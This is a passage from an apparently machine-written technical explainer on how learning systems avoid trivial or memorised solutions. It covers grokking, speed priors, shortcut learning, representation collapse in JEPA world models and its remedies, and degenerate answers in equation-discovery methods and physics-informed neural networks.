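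The speeds of generalising and memorising were a better guide. Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size took to generalise, and how long they took to memorise the same number of random labels. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more. Across ten clock sizes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking became consistent. Grokking became consistent at about 32 per cent fewer parameters than the size at which the times were equal.

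Extrapolating from these results, they predicted that no size of network would grok consistently above about 168 hours. None of the sizes they tried did so at 193, 197 or 199 hours, but there were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. A lookup table can therefore fit inside a network and still never appear, because gradient descent finds the rule first. Which solution appears first depends on how quickly training finds each one, while how simple each solution is matters for which one lasts.

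### Charging for running time

A preference for short programs places no limit on how long they run. Levin's Kt complexity adds a charge for time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it as

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p, x) \,\}$$

where |p| is the length of the program p and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs one bit.

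Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior turns a similar charge into a probability. It comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so an extra bit of length halves the time available. Filan and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, the resulting prior is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p, x)}$$

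where the sum covers all programs that print x. They also propose a variant that follows Kt more closely, with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|).

These priors give little weight to short programs that run for a very long time. For example, Hutter's program that prints every binary number is only a few lines long, but a patternless history of a million bits will typically not appear in its output until after about 2^1,000,000 digits. Kt would add about a million bits for that running time. Under Filan and colleagues' variant, all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

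Both priors can still be used to learn a sequence that a program generates in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The number of mistakes in predictions from either prior then grows only logarithmically with that length. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both are computable, but approximating Schmidhuber's prior can take time exponential in the length of the data, and the variant can take doubly exponential time.

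But penalising running time doesn't always favour rules, because lookup tables are fast. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to state and 2^50 steps to produce some answers, while a program that stores those answers takes 130 bits and 2^8 steps. The last column of this table shows the score in bits under Schmidhuber's prior, which counts length twice.

| Program | Length alone | Kt | Schmidhuber's prior |
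|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rule | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Stored answers | 130 | 138 | 268 |

Length alone and Schmidhuber's prior both favour the rule, while Kt favours the stored answers. If the rule takes the same time for each answer, adding cases soon helps it under Kt too, because doubling the number of cases roughly doubles the length of the stored answers but adds only one bit to the rule's Kt.

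Memorising can keep its advantage much longer when the rule's computation time doubles with each new case. Each case then adds one bit to the rule's time penalty. A list of yes-or-no answers also grows by one bit per case, so the rule's score barely improves relative to the list's. If the rule takes 100 bits and the list has an overhead of 20, the list has the lower Kt until there are about 2^80 cases. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the rule would overtake the list after about 150 cases.

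A heavier penalty on running time favours lookup tables more strongly. Finding an entry in a sorted table of 502 rows takes at most nine comparisons, however hard the answers were to compute. If a designer sets a strict time limit for each answer, the table may be the only program that meets it.

### When a short rule works in new places

Even a rule that is simpler than every lookup table may fail outside the training data. Yang and colleagues give an example with rings of points joined by lines. In training, every positive example is a single ring with two marked points directly opposite each other, and every negative example is two separate rings with one marked point on each. The rule "the marked points are connected" fits every example and is simpler than measuring the distance between them, but it gives the wrong answer when the marked points lie on the same ring and are not opposite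 each other.

Yang and colleagues propose hiding from the model any input that the intended rule doesn't need. They trained models on the whole record of a computation, and also trained recursive models, which are given only the current subproblem. They proved that if a rule fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the relevant part of the record, it must depend on something irrelevant. Such a rule will get some subproblem right within a training record but wrong when the same subproblem appears alone.

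In the experiments, the recursive models and the models that read everything both answered at least 99.6 per cent of problems correctly when the records were no longer than the training limit of 595 tokens. On records 1.5 to 2 times that limit, the recursive models still scored 99.6 per cent, while the models that read everything fell to 14.2 per cent. Guessing would score about 10 per cent.

To find out what the failing models had learned, Yang and colleagues planted six shortcuts in the training data, then tested the models on data where the shortcuts no longer worked. The models that read everything scored between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent, and between 70 and 99 per cent of their answers matched the shortcut. The recursive models, which had no access to the shortcuts, scored at least 86 per cent.

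A model that reads only the relevant information and fits the training data is guaranteed to be right only on subproblems that appeared in training. A lookup table of those subproblems would do just as well, so hiding irrelevant information doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general rule. The recursive models' accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent on the longest records, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

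## Why do learned world models collapse to a constant, and what prevents it?

A classifier that always gives the same answer fails on the first training example with a different label, because the labels come from outside the network. Some systems that learn from images produce their own prediction targets. They turn each image into a short code and learn to predict the next image's code, so they can make every prediction correct by giving all images the same code. Researchers call this representation collapse. It is a central problem in training world models, which a system uses to predict the results of its actions.

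### A perfect score for a constant code

The problem is easiest to see in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA has an encoder f, which turns an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, into a code, which is a list of numbers. A predictor g forecasts the next code from the current code and the action aₜ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the forecast and the next code:

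$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(o_t), a_t) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A JEPA predicts codes instead of pixels, so it can leave out details that don't matter, but it can also leave out everything. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the trivial solution, in which the encoder f gives every observation the same code z* and the predictor g always predicts z*. The error is then zero for any video and any sequence of actions, and no other solution has a lower loss because a squared distance can't be negative.

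An informative code usually has a higher prediction error than a constant one. If an object in the video moves at random, a code that records its position produces an error at every step, while the constant code produces none. In a fully predictable world, an informative code could also reach zero error, but the constant encoder would still have the shorter description, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to leave the constant solution. More data doesn't help, because the constant code fits every new video perfectly.

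The loss also falls as informative codes shrink towards a constant one. If we multiply every code by 0.1 and adjust the predictor to the new scale, each error shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the squared-error loss falls to a hundredth. The codes still contain the same information, but the differences between them are only a tenth as large.

Training doesn't always reach this solution. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained a small JEPA on pictures of a single moving dot, with no protection against collapse, all positions of the dot ended up with essentially the same code. Larger networks collapsed only partly. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, a linear readout of the unprotected codes explained 29 per cent of the variation in the agent's position, compared with 99 per cent for protected codes. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) cites earlier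 work suggesting that JEPAs may have a built-in learning bias against collapse. But even partial collapse made planning much worse in all four tasks that Ivashkov and colleagues tried.

### Rebuilding the observation

One remedy is to add a decoder that must rebuild each image from its code. A single code can't produce different images, so the reconstruction error rises whenever the codes lose visible information. Dreamer, a family of world models, learns this way.

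Using a reconstruction loss assumes that visible detail is worth recording. Pixel error gives more weight to a large moving background than to a small object that a robot has to grasp. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) added a reconstruction loss to a small JEPA for robot control, and its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent. They suggest that the loss made the model encode details irrelevant to the task. Results with this loss varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

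Nor does rebuilding guarantee that the code will contain anything. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each input x a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), and the decoder gives the probability of the input once the code is known, p(x|z). Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log_2 p(x \mid z)] + \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

where p(z) is a fixed prior over codes. This is the length of a two-part code. The first term is the number of bits needed to state the input once the code is known. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the net number of bits spent on the code. It is zero when every input gets the same distribution p(z), which means that the code contains no information about the input.

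The total can also be written as

$$-\log_2 p(x) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$$

Here p(x) is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the input, and p(z|x) is the distribution over codes given by Bayes's rule. The second term is the penalty for an encoder that only approximates Bayes's rule.

Suppose the images take 1,000 bits each on average under the best possible model. A strong decoder that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones might reach 1,000 bits with no help from the code. If the model puts 200 bits into the code, it still needs at least 800 for the pixels, so the total is no shorter. An encoder that is inexact by 5 bits raises the total to 1,005, so the model does better by ignoring the code, a failure called posterior collapse.

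A weak decoder that treats the pixels as independent can shorten the total description by using the code. It might need 1,600 bits without a code, but only 1,100 with a 200-bit code for the main shapes, for a total of 1,300. With a strong decoder, as in ideal MDL, moving information between the code and the rest of the description leaves the total unchanged. Designers can encourage use of the code by limiting the decoder or by leaving the first few bits of the code out of the total.

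Posterior collapse does less damage than the collapse of a JEPA, because the decoder still contains a good model of the images even though the codes are useless as summaries. A JEPA has no decoder, so it contains no model once it collapses.

### Slowly changing targets

Many JEPAs use a second encoder to produce the targets. Its parameters θ′ are a moving average of the first encoder's parameters θ:

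$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

with τ slightly below 1. Training also stops the gradient at the targets. This means that each step adjusts the predictor and the first encoder to match the targets, but never adjusts the targets to match the predictions.

The constant solution remains possible because if both encoders give every input the code z*, the error is zero and the averaging step changes nothing. The method depends on training following a path that avoids this solution, and researchers only partly understand why it usually does. Maes and colleagues note that the procedure does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective. *Drive vs. Decay* mentions one possible explanation, that the predictor acts as a hidden penalty on codes with too little variance.

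A model trained with slowly changing targets can still come close to collapse. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) compared several remedies using the same networks and data. With this one, the codes for a simulated pendulum had an effective rank of 1.6 out of a possible 32, so almost all their variation lay in one or two directions.

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, offers a theorem against collapse. VJEPA predicts a probability distribution over the target's code Z_T instead of a single code. Its loss is

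$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\phi(Z_T \mid Z_C, \xi_T)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\theta'}(Z_T \mid x_T)\,\|\,p(Z_T))$$

where Z_C is the code for the visible context, ξ_T specifies which missing part to predict, and q is the slow encoder's distribution for the target x_T. The theorem concludes that a constant context encoder can't be the best solution, given two assumptions:

- At least two targets receive different distributions from the slow encoder.
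- The predictor is able to give different forecasts for different contexts.

If the context code is constant, the predictor has to give the same forecast for all targets of the same kind. With four equally common and clearly different targets, for example, encoding the target takes 2 more bits per case with that forecast than with one that identifies the right target.

The argument also holds only if the context is informative about the target. If both were independent coin tosses, a constant context code would do as well as any other. The first assumption is a more serious weakness, because the slow encoder is a delayed copy of the encoder that might collapse. If that encoder became constant and stayed constant, the slow encoder would follow and the assumption would fail. With τ = 0.99, the slow encoder's old parameters keep only about 0.004 per cent of their weight after 1,000 steps.

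The theorem shows that varied targets keep the context codes varied, but the loss doesn't keep the targets varied. For any slow encoder, we can take the target distribution that gives the lowest loss and use it for every input. A predictor that always forecasts this distribution then has a loss no higher than before, so something other than the loss has to keep the targets varied.

Freezing the target encoder rules out collapse. DINO-WM uses an encoder that other researchers had already trained on about 124 million images, and trains only the predictor. This assumes that an encoder trained on general photographs captures the distinctions a robot will need.

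### Penalising codes that vary too little

Another approach is to penalise collapse directly. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun did this in *VICReg* (2021), which compares the codes in each batch of training examples. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes its two penalties as

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\!\left(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

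Here d is the number of coordinates in a code, zʲ is the j-th coordinate, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between two coordinates. The usual target γ is 1, and the original program sets ε to 0.0001. With these values, v is 0.99 for a constant code, which has no variance, and zero once every coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1.

The variance penalty alone would allow the encoder to copy one varying number into every coordinate. The covariance penalty, c, prevents this, since it would be 191 for a code with 192 identical coordinates, each with variance 1. But covariance detects only linear relationships. If one coordinate is distributed symmetrically around zero and another is computed from its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

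Balestriero and LeCun proposed a stricter requirement in *LeJEPA* (2025): the codes should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Their penalty, SIGReg, projects the codes onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a standard bell curve. For values h₁ to h_N along one direction, the test measures

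$$T = \int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{ith_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt$$

where w(t) is a weighting function. The average describes the values, and e^(−t²/2) is what it would be for a standard bell curve. If all the codes are zero, the average is 1 for every t, so the penalty is positive. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a distribution that passes the test in every direction is the required Gaussian.

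*LeJEPA* justifies this target with a proof that isotropic Gaussian codes minimise the worst-case error on later tasks. Its tests covered more than 60 network designs, with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg doesn't reach its target in practice. They argue that the target conflicts with the other part of the loss, because that part links a code's length to its direction, and the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their replacement sets the distributions of length and direction separately. On ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs, it reached the same accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This criticism applies to the Gaussian target and isn't evidence that LeJEPA's codes collapse.

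LeWorldModel applies SIGReg to robot control. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each image into 192 numbers, and its predictor has about 10 million. Maes and colleagues trained both together on recorded images and actions, without rewards, using only two terms:

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$$

To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then samples 300 sequences of actions, predicts the code each would lead to, and keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal's code. It samples new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats this up to 30 times.

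On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent for DINO-WM and 78 per cent for PLDM. PLDM is an earlier JEPA that adds six terms to its prediction loss, including variance and covariance penalties. LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. LeWorldModel's success rate stayed above 80 per cent for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 but fell sharply at 0.5, where the penalty outweighed the prediction loss.

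The Gaussian penalty doesn't account for LeWorldModel's whole lead over PLDM. LeWorldModel uses dropout, a common technique, to randomly switch off a tenth of its predictor's units during training. Without dropout, its success rate was also 78 per cent.

LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals on the simplest task, TwoRoom, in which a dot moves through a door to a goal in another room. Maes and colleagues suggest that a scene with so little variety can't easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. A linear readout recovered the dot's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's codes, as it did from PLDM's. The codes still contained the position, so the difficulty must lie in how they are arranged, in the predictor or in the planning.

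### Recovering the action

Ivashkov and colleagues replaced the penalty on spread with a second prediction task. An inverse model h receives two successive codes and has to work out which action came between them:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

If the code is constant, h receives the same input every time. Its best prediction is then the average action, which gives an error equal to the variance of the actions. If the error is lower than that, the codes are not constant. The codes could still shrink, because h can magnify small differences, but the loss would rise if those differences disappeared.

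This changes which information the codes keep. In one test, the agent controlled one dot while a second moved at random. The codes recorded the first dot's position but not the second's, because recording the second would have added prediction errors without helping to identify the action. In another test, the researchers trained a decoder afterwards to show what the codes contained. When the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it, the decoder produced a blurred shape in the right place. When the agent could also rotate it, the triangle's orientation became visible. When there were no actions, the codes collapsed.

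The method matched SIGReg on three two-dimensional tasks. On Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent for SIGReg. The size of that advantage depends on the set-up. Both systems received only one image at a time, whereas the original LeWorldModel uses three on this task and succeeded in 73 per cent of trials when another group tested it. Action recovery also needs more tuning. The best λ for TwoRoom was 0.1, but that value made performance nearly random on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm.

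*No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses a similar principle but has the model pick out the true action from a set of alternatives, which a constant encoder can't do better than chance.

Both versions assume that actions vary and have visible effects. For example, neither rewards a driving model for encoding a traffic light unless the actions of the drivers in the data depended on it. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* that different action sequences can lead to the same final position, so two images several steps apart may not determine which actions were taken between them.

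### Varied codes that leave out what matters

Codes that are useless for control can fully satisfy a penalty meant to keep codes spread out. Suppose each training video has its own background, and the encoder assigns each background a random point from a 192-dimensional Gaussian. If every frame of a video gets that point as its code, the next code is always predictable. Across a large batch of different videos, the codes have the right variance, no correlations and a Gaussian shape, but they contain no information about moving objects.

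Real encoders can drift in this direction. *MotionJEPA* (2026) addresses what it calls temporal feature collapse and notes that JEPA-based planners have been sensitive to background changes. Maes and colleagues saw a temporary form of it in LeWorldModel, whose codes mainly recorded slowly changing features early in training.

*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, "causal dynamics information collapse", in which the model predicts nearly the same change in the code for two actions with different physical effects. Penalties on spread can't detect this because they measure the spread of all the codes together, regardless of which action produced each one.

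To measure the problem, Qiao and colleagues ran the same 12 sequences of actions in each of 100 situations from TwoRoom. They then checked whether sequences with very different physical results also had very different predicted results. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation was only 0.35. The sequence that the model predicted would change the code most had a physical effect that was, on average, 15 per cent smaller than the largest of the 12.

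AVL-JEPA keeps SIGReg and adds two stages of training. In the first, the model also has to recover actions. In the second, it learns to make the same predictions from slightly noisy images as from clean ones, while action recovery continues to count. On the TwoRoom test, the correlation rose to 0.53 and the shortfall fell to 6 per cent. The table shows success rates in planning, in per cent:

| Images given to the planner | Push-T: LeWorldModel | Push-T: AVL-JEPA | TwoRoom: LeWorldModel | TwoRoom: AVL-JEPA |
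|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0 | 96.0 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Strong random noise | 15.3 | 81.5 | 65.7 | 88.7 |
| Strong shift in colour saturation | 14.0 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 86.7 |

Part of the improvement under noise probably comes from training on noisy images, which LeWorldModel did not do. The saturation results are more informative because neither model trained on such shifts. Action recovery also appears to help by itself. On Push-T, LeWorldModel favoured the same sequence of actions for a clean image and a noisy one in 45 per cent of cases. The first stage of AVL-JEPA raised this to 76 per cent without any noisy training images, and the second raised it to 93 per cent. But on TwoRoom, the first stage made almost no difference to this measure.

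Codes can also lose individual facts while keeping most others. In LeWorldModel's codes for the Cube task, the cube's position was easy to read, but the gripper's orientation was almost absent. Yan and colleagues found that adding action recovery didn't help. The correlation between the true orientation and the best readout stayed at or below 0.11, but it rose to 0.98 when they trained the codes to match the robot's own record of its joints and gripper. Because that record includes the gripper's orientation, the result shows that the codes can hold this information, but not that a model would learn to encode it without such training. *PhyLatent* (2026) also reports that some physically distinct states remain close together in LeWorldModel's codes.

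Planning also depends on how far apart the codes are. Hu tested this with a simulated cup on a table. A light push slides the cup a short way. A hard push slides it twice as far but has an 80 per cent chance of tipping it over, after which no action has any effect. Each model learned from 50,000 random moves and then planned by choosing actions whose predicted codes were close to the code of the goal.

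The codes from VICReg and LeWorldModel were far from collapse, with an effective rank of 25 to 32 out of 32 across Hu's environments. Both models reached goals three steps away in at least 96 per cent of trials. With goals 40 steps away, they and the model with slowly changing targets failed in 38 to 52 per cent of trials, mostly because the cup tipped over. In a two-dimensional plot, the codes for tipped cups were mixed with those for upright ones.

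Better predictions would not have solved the problem. When Hu replaced the learned predictor with the exact physics, LeWorldModel still failed in 54 per cent of trials and VICReg in 46 per cent. The codes may record that the cup has tipped, in a form that a trained readout could find. But if a tipped cup near the goal has almost the same code as an upright one, a planner that measures distance between codes will treat tipping the cup as progress.

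Hu's alternative, Sense, measures distance in one direction:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\ y_i - x_i)$$

The distance from an upright cup to a tipped one can therefore be short while the distance back is long. The encoder is given one image and a batch of candidates, and is trained to place the candidate that came later in the same recording closest. With 256 candidates, a constant code gives each a probability of 1/256. Hu proved that changing a constant encoder slightly towards any encoder that places the true later images closer than average lowers the loss, so a constant code is not a local minimum.

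Sense failed in none of the distant cup trials. When Hu used an ordinary two-way distance with the same training method, 33 per cent of the trials ended with a tipped cup, so the improvement came from making the distance directional. In the pendulum task, Sense still failed in 33 per cent of the most distant trials. The distances also reflect only what happened in the recordings. If a robot could set a cup upright but never did so during training, Sense would assign a long distance from the tipped cup to the upright one.

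A similar loss can occur outside robotics. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) describes an economic model in which people can pay for protection that makes a disaster less likely. A network that estimated the future only from the current state did not capture the effect of choosing more protection, and in the computed solution people bought none. When the network also received the action as an input, the solution had the right amount of protection.

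Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when a JEPA recovers the separate variables that drive a scene, such as each object's position and speed. They combine the prediction loss with a reward for high-entropy codes, which are spread over many values. At the best solution, the codes keep all the information that helps to predict the next state, but each number in a code may still mix several variables. A mixed code can predict familiar situations perfectly, yet if the friction on one object changes, many of the code's numbers will behave differently at once.

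Their theorem rules out such mixtures if the image determines the hidden state and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. For d hidden variables, it requires at least 2d + 1 suitable actions, or nine for a scene with four variables. If the actions all affect the scene similarly, a code that mixes the variables may fit the recordings as well as one that separates them.

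## How do programs that search for scientific laws avoid trivial ones?

In the conservation of energy, the value of an expression stays constant while all its variables change. A program told to find an expression that stays constant over the data can succeed by returning a single number, much as a JEPA can predict perfectly by giving every image the same code. Programs that discover equations, solve them or learn rules can fail in similar ways.

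### Expressions that are bound to be constant

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Schmidt and Lipson searched for conservation laws in recordings of springs and pendulums. They point out that infinitely many expressions, such as sin²x + cos²x, stay constant whatever the motion. Others are almost constant, such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), which stays between 4.5699 and 4.5700 when x is between −1 and 1. Preferring short expressions makes the problem worse, because a single number is shorter than any law.

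Their remedy is to score a candidate by whether it predicts how the variables change relative to one another. Take a mass on a spring, with position x, velocity v and acceleration −4x. In a short time dt, the position changes by v dt and the velocity by −4x dt, so the recording shows

$$\frac{dx}{dv} = -\frac{v}{4x}$$

If an expression f(x, v) is constant during the motion, the effects of the two changes on f must cancel. The candidate therefore predicts

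$$\frac{dx}{dv} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial v}{\partial f/\partial x}$$

where each partial derivative is the rate at which f changes when only that variable changes. The table compares some candidates at the moment when x is 0.6 and v is 1.6. The recorded value of dx/dv is then −0.67.

| Candidate | Predicted dx/dv |
|---|---|
| v² + 4x² (proportional to the energy) | −0.67 |
| v² + x² | −2.67 |
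| 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) | 0 |
| sin²x + cos²x | none (0/0) |

The energy matches the recording at every other moment too. The near-constant fails because it doesn't contain v, and the identity fails because both its derivatives are zero. In their supplement, Schmidt and Lipson combine the errors over N data points into the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + \left|\frac{\Delta x_i}{\Delta v_i} - \frac{\delta x_i}{\delta v_i}\right|\right)$$

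where the first ratio comes from the data and the second from the candidate. A perfect score is zero. The logarithm limits the influence of moments when a ratio becomes huge because its denominator is close to zero.

Their formula for the candidate's ratio leaves out the minus sign, though they note that the sign can be changed. Without the minus sign, the energy fails the test and v² − 4x² gets a perfect score. That expression is proportional to the spring's Lagrangian, which is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. The Lagrangian isn't constant, but it is still useful because physicists can derive the equation of motion from it.

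The program started with random expressions, repeatedly altered and recombined them, and kept the most accurate ones of each length. It returned about ten expressions, and a person chose among them. Accuracy usually jumped at a certain length, and in all of Schmidt and Lipson's experiments the expression at the jump was an exact law. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the search took 30 to 40 hours. Starting the search with terms from the laws of simpler systems cut this to 7 or 8 hours.

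The data also affected which law the program found. When Schmidt and Lipson supplied only fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum, the program found conservation of angular momentum. That law is shorter than the energy law, but it is only approximately true, and only at high speeds, where gravity matters little. When they added recordings of slow swings, the program found the exact energy law.

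### What the score takes for granted

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, found that the published score for systems with more than two variables excludes nothing. For a pair of variables x and y, let r be the value of dx/dy in the data, and let a and b be the partial derivatives of f for x and y. Instead of dividing b by a, the published score divides the first of these expressions by the second:

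$$b + ar \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + \frac{b}{r}$$

The first expression is r times the second, so their ratio equals r, the value in the data, whatever f is. Every expression for which the ratio is defined therefore gets a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson had worked through this cancellation for the energy of the double pendulum and taken it as confirmation that the score identified the law.

Hillar and Sommer checked the result on the original spring recordings. The published score was flat across the candidates they plotted, while a score that explicitly uses the equations of mechanics peaked at the energy. Anyone can check the algebra, although the journal *Science* rejected their comment and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to their 2009 version.

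Since the program did find real laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it used ordinary partial derivatives, as in the spring example. They argue that this version builds in Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law, depending on the sign, which contradicts the claim that the program had no prior knowledge of physics.

This objection is overstated for a single spring. With the minus sign, matching dx/dv is equivalent to being constant during the motion, regardless of the laws of mechanics. The objection is stronger for systems with several moving parts. In those systems, a quantity is conserved if the effects of all the changes cancel in total, but the score requires the effects of one pair of variables to cancel separately. Hamilton's equations guarantee this separate cancellation for the energy in suitable coordinates, but it may not hold for other conserved quantities.

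The energy also gets the same score as its square or any other function of it, because they all predict the same ratio. Only the preference for short expressions selects the energy itself.

### Equations with every coefficient set to zero

Other programs look for the equation that governs how a system changes. One of them, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), starts with a library of possible terms, such as 1, x, x² and sin x. It tries to write the rate of change, ẋ, as a weighted sum of as few of these terms as possible. Setting every coefficient to zero would give ẋ = 0, which is false for any system that changes.

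This protection disappears when the law contains a fraction. Mangan, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring biological networks by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, give the example of an enzyme that breaks down a substance with concentration x:

$$\dot{x} = 0.6 - \frac{1.5x}{0.3 + x}$$

A library of all possible fractions would be far too large. Multiplying both sides by 0.3 + x and collecting the terms gives an equation without fractions:

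$$0.18 - 0.9x - 0.3\dot{x} - x\dot{x} = 0$$

Its four terms come from a library of ten, which contains the powers of x up to x⁴ and the same powers multiplied by ẋ. But the program now has to find coefficients that make the terms sum to zero, and the sparsest choice is to set them all to zero. The resulting equation, 0 = 0, is an empty hypothesis because it holds for every possible data set. It appears to fit perfectly because the program's score leaves out the length of the data's description.

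Mangan and colleagues' method, implicit SINDy, first finds all the combinations of coefficients that make the candidate terms sum to zero. It then looks for the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients, excluding the trivial solution in which all are zero. On simulated enzyme data, the error dropped from about 0.01 to 0.00001 when the equation reached four terms, and those four terms gave the correct law. Multiplying the whole equation by x would give another four-term solution, but it represents the same law because the extra factor cancels.

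The weakness of this method is noise. With exact data, only a few combinations make the total zero. With noisy data, many more come close, and the program can't tell which of them reflect the law. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, avoid the problem by moving one term to the other side and fixing its coefficient at 1. For the enzyme, the program might have to explain xẋ:

$$x\dot{x} = 0.18 - 0.9x - 0.3\dot{x}$$

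Setting the remaining coefficients to zero would now predict that xẋ is always zero, which the data contradict. Nobody knows in advance which terms belong to the law, so SINDy-PI tries each in turn. A term that doesn't belong usually produces a long, inaccurate equation, while those that do should all lead to the same short law, which provides a check.

Solving for all the terms at once creates a new trivial answer, in which each term equals itself. This answer fits the data exactly and uses only one coefficient per term. Kaheman and colleagues exclude it by leaving each term out of the equation that predicts it.

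On the enzyme model, SINDy-PI tolerated more than 100,000 times as much noise as implicit SINDy. It also needed only about a twelfth as much data as implicit SINDy for the hardest equation in a model of how yeast breaks down sugar. But it misidentified the equations of a double pendulum when the noise was larger.

The choice of library can also bring back trivial identities. If it contains 1, sin²x and cos²x, the program can return 1 = sin²x + cos²x. Requiring the term on the left to contain ẋ doesn't help if the library also contains ẋ sin²x and ẋ cos²x, because the program can then return ẋ = ẋ sin²x + ẋ cos²x. Fixing one coefficient excludes 0 = 0, but whoever builds the library still has to leave out redundant terms.

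### Networks that solve an equation with zero

In other problems, scientists know the equation and need its solution. A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and outputs a value u(x, t). Training reduces the residual, which is the amount by which u violates the equation, at a finite set of sampled points. It also penalises errors in the starting and boundary values.

A standard test is the convection equation, which describes a wave moving at a constant speed, here 50:

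$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + 50\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x, 0) = \sin x$$

The solution is sin(x − 50t), but u = 0 also satisfies the equation and violates only the starting condition. A network can satisfy the starting condition, and the equation at every sampled point, by matching the sine wave at the start and then dropping to zero between two sampled times. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sub-Sequential Physics-Informed Learning with State Space Model* that for any finite set of sampled points, infinitely many functions satisfy the equation exactly at those points and violate it almost everywhere else.

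*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2022) explains how training can reach a trivial solution. The network gets correct values only at the initial time and the boundaries, so the correct solution has to spread inwards from there. If the network's output settles on zero in the interior first, a narrow band of large residuals separates that region from the correct one. The R3 method keeps sampled points where the residual is high and replaces the others at random, so that points accumulate in this band.

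Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to neural networks' preference for simple functions and to the gaps between sampled points. They replace the ordinary network with a state-space model, which processes a sequence of times. The sequences overlap, so the model makes several predictions for each point, and an alignment penalty pushes these predictions to agree. They report errors up to 86.3 per cent lower than those of the best earlier designs. Another 2025 paper attributes the problem to rounding and recommends 64-bit arithmetic, because training in 32-bit arithmetic can stop too early.

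In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, He and Yuan (2026) tested both remedies with matched random starts. The table shows how many of five runs had an error below 5 per cent on the convection equation and on a reaction equation.

| Network | Convection, 32-bit | Convection, 64-bit | Reaction, 32-bit | Reaction, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State-space, no alignment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
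| State-space with alignment | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

On the convection equation, the alignment penalty, not the state-space model alone, made the difference. But the 5 per cent error limit for success understates the effect of numerical precision. An output of zero everywhere would have an error of 100 per cent, and the ordinary 32-bit networks had errors of 80 to 101 per cent. With 64-bit arithmetic, four of the five networks had errors of 4.5 to 8 per cent, so they had mostly escaped the trivial solution even though only one counted as a success.

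### Overfitting and resting points

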